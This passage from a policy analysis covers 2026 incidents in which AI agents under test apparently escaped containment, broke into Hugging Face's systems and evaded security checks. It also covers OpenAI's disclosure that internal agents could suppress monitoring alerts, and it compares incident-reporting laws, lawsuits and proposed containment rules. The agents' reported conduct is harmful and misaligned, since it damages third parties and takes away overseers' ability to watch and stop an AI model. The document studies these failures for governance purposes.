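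It is unclear whether METR has since published a review of these incidents or of the one at UK AISI. The main published analyses of the UK AISI incident are detailed but not independent, because they come from the institute, which ran the test, and from Anthropic, which supplied the model responsible for most of the unauthorised actions.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside investigators also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

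OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe the violations more specifically.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

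Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she could still read because OpenAI's IT staff had failed to remove her access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers' account of their own conduct is not impartial. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear when the researchers acted. If the rules were unclear, careful employees may now tell an outside investigator such as METR less than they are allowed to, and METR could not easily tell what it had missed.

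Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to honour a public commitment that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Written permission like that Anthropic has given its staff would protect employees who speak to an investigator and let a company enforce real limits fairly.

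### Should an outsider approve the test beforehand?

The main argument for requiring outside approval before the most dangerous tests is that a later investigation can improve the next test but can't bring back a copy that has spread. Another argument is fairness, because the developers decided how much risk to take, while Hugging Face and the people who installed Claude's malicious package suffered some of the harm from tests they had not agreed to.

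OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports independent assessments and stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before deployment. These would help with release decisions, but a developer may run its most dangerous capability tests months earlier, so approval at release would come too late to make those tests safer.

The most obvious objection to outside approval is delay. Spending ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July would take about 23,500 hours, or nearly twelve years for one full-time reviewer. Outsiders would therefore have to approve a plan covering many runs, and review it again if the model, its tools or its connections changed. Even then, waiting is a safety risk, because the developer knows less about a model that its staff may already be using. Question tests could go ahead in the meantime, since they need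 little containment.

There may also be too few qualified reviewers. Three people carried out the investigation at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI. Organisations with the right skills, such as METR and UK AISI, also run tests, so they would need somebody else to review their own plans. UK AISI's July incident shows that expert evaluators can misjudge their own containment. It would therefore be sensible to reserve outside approval for full replication attempts and for component tests with any connection to real systems.

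Developers also worry about secrecy, because a reviewer would need to know how they protect their model weights, and leaking that information could help someone steal them. METR's work at OpenAI suggests that reviewers can examine sensitive material on site and publish much less than they have seen. For an approval, they might publish only the decision, the conditions and any dissent.

A reviewer who rejects a test is harder to protect if the developer chooses the reviewers and can end their access, because it can look for more agreeable ones next time. A public body could appoint the reviewers instead, or the developer could commit in advance to a panel that it cannot replace while a test is under review.

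## What must be reported when a test gets out, and to whom?

Even a test that outsiders have approved can go wrong, and public authorities can respond only if somebody tells them. By late 2026 two laws required the largest AI developers to report some accidents. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), known as SB 53.

The other is the EU's AI Act, which obliges companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for these reports. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other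 way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A third law, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk the same way.

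### The rules side by side

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Exfiltration of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks, self-exfiltration, deaths, and serious harm to health, property or the environment |
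| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act |
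| A model copies itself out and nobody is hurt | Usually no report | A report within 5 days |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered, if training used enough computing power | Disputed |
| Behaviour during a test | Deception does not count if the test was designed to elicit it | No exception for tests |

### When a model copies itself out

SB 53's clause on exfiltration of model weights requires the developer to report the loss only if it "results in death or bodily injury", whether a person or the model itself took the weights. The clause would not apply if a model copied itself to a stranger's server and nobody was hurt.

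Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An escaped copy might eventually do that much harm, but by then a report would do little to help find it.

The clause most relevant to tests covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, developers would have to report the expected results of their own deception tests. But the exception applies whether or not the test stayed contained, so if an agent slipped past a monitor as evaluators had told it to and then reached the real internet, the developer could argue that it had nothing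 to report.

Samwald and colleagues set a much lower threshold for reporting. Their definition of self-exfiltration includes a model gaining access to its weights in secure storage, even if it never moves them and nobody is hurt. The developer must report within five days, even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused a serious breach. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

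Unlike a serious incident, a near miss doesn't need its own report under the code, although the developer may have to reassess its risks in response. In a near miss, a serious incident could have happened but didn't, such as when an agent leaves its sandbox but stops at the next barrier. The boundary between a near miss and a serious incident is unclear. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

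### Models that never leave the company

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a research model can count even if the developer never releases it. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

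The EU's position is less clear. The code refers to the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But it is a guide to complying with the Act, and The Next Web reports that the Act's duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. A developer could therefore argue that an accident with an unreleased model falls outside the Act.

Because the gaps in the two laws overlap, a developer might have no clear duty to tell anyone about the accident that containment for a replication test is meant to prevent. Suppose an unreleased model copies its weights out during such a test and nobody is hurt. California would probably not require a report, because there was no injury and the test was designed to elicit the behaviour. In the EU, the developer could argue that the model was never on the market.

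### Applying the rules to Hugging Face

OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. Counting from that day, the code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach was 25 July, and any report required under SB 53 was due by 4 August.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion. They conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one in this case.

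The doubt arises because OpenAI says an internal research model, which it never put on the market, carried out most of the attack. The case for a duty to report is stronger for the second model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. The code treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so the rules would still cover GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers switched off for a test. On this reading, however, the duty to report would depend on which models happened to be in the test.

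It is also unclear when the five days began. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found signs that somebody had taken administrator control of the package store. If they had treated this as a serious breach and suspected their own agents, the first report would have been due by 10 July, the day before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Writing it would have made staff explain how the agents were using the store, though the report might not have stopped the test, especially as the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August.

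Three of the four kinds of incident that must be reported under SB 53 do not fit the known facts. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, no weights are known to have left, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind, which involves deception, could apply. The Next Web reports that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

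A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal EU report on a different incident, the attack on RubyGems, but said the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Neither SB 53's reporting rules nor the code's require a developer to warn an organisation that the developer's agent has broken into, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require it in some cases. The victim often needs this warning most, because it has to change its passwords and look for anything the agent left behind.

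### Does any law require containment?

A duty to report an accident does not require a developer to prevent it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights and manage the risk of a model getting around oversight. The law doesn't specify how to isolate a test, who must watch it or how quickly staff must be able to stop it.

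A developer could therefore be fined for breaking a precise containment rule it has published. Violations of a vague rule would be harder to catch, so companies have a reason to write less specific frameworks. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it does not require developers to promise more.

The EU code comes closer to a containment requirement. Companies that follow it must reduce the risk of self-exfiltration by sandboxing their models, or achieve the same result another way. They must also keep a register of everywhere they store unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. When they give evaluators a model with few safeguards, they must take "appropriate security measures for the evaluations".

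These measures have two limits as rules for tests. The security commitment is meant to protect weights, but in the Hugging Face intrusion, agents caused harm without their weights being moved. The commitment also stops applying once a developer has made a model's weights public, and it exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public, so it would not cover experiments with open models like those of Air and colleagues.

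Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets specific containment requirements for a capability test. The AI Act does require companies to secure their models and infrastructure. A regulator might use that duty against a badly contained test, but would first have to overcome the objection about unreleased models.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, which means harm to rights the community shares. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than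 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

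OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had been open about the incident, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. The accidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his first point, but they are not evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what the company said and knew at the time.

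The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and to be placed under court orders that would change how it works. These could be the first binding containment rules for an AI developer's tests, though they would apply only to OpenAI.

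Other states have acted too. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which the coalition alleges lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI says the model was internal, and some legal duties may depend on whether a company has released a model.

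The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Like California, the agency is relying on a general law against unfair or deceptive practices. Such laws are useful against a company that has made false promises about its tests, but weaker against one that has made none.

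The EU AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

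### What pending bills and the Paris Call would add

Three major proposals on advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do the most to regulate testing. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would give an organisation in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim and give developers a financial reason to contain their tests. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the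 most dangerous tests happen before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared alerts would help when several developers use the same outside evaluator, as four did with Irregular. But the Call sets no deadlines, and two of those four, Google and Meta, did not sign it.

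### Binding rules or voluntary standards?

One argument for binding rules is that reporting an escape, even within five days, does not bring back a copy that has spread. Voluntary standards also apply only to companies that accept them, and following them costs money and causes delays, as OpenAI's move to safer environments showed. A law that covered both a careful company and its rival would reduce the advantage the rival would gain by skipping this work.

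Supporters of voluntary standards can point out that containment methods quickly go out of date. The EU code, published in July 2025, gives virtual machines as an example of a sandbox that reduces the risk of self-exfiltration. About a year later, agents were escaping from ordinary virtual machines. A developer could have complied with a law that simply required virtual machines and still been badly protected. Developers can revise their own standards within weeks, and they usually know more about their systems than a regulator.

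Binding rules could also make companies less candid. California is using OpenAI's published findings against the company, so other developers may decide to publish less. To limit this problem, lawmakers made official reports confidential under SB 53, and under the EU code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But confidentiality also prevents other developers from learning from accidents they don't hear about. California's emergency office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

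Methods become outdated, which is a reason to keep particular techniques out of law, but a law could still require developers to contain their tests. The code's security rules already take this approach by stating an objective, suggesting a method and letting a company use another that works as well. A law on dangerous tests could require developers to keep agents out of systems whose owners have not agreed to take part, and leave the methods to technical standards that experts revise often. It would need to cover unreleased models explicitly.
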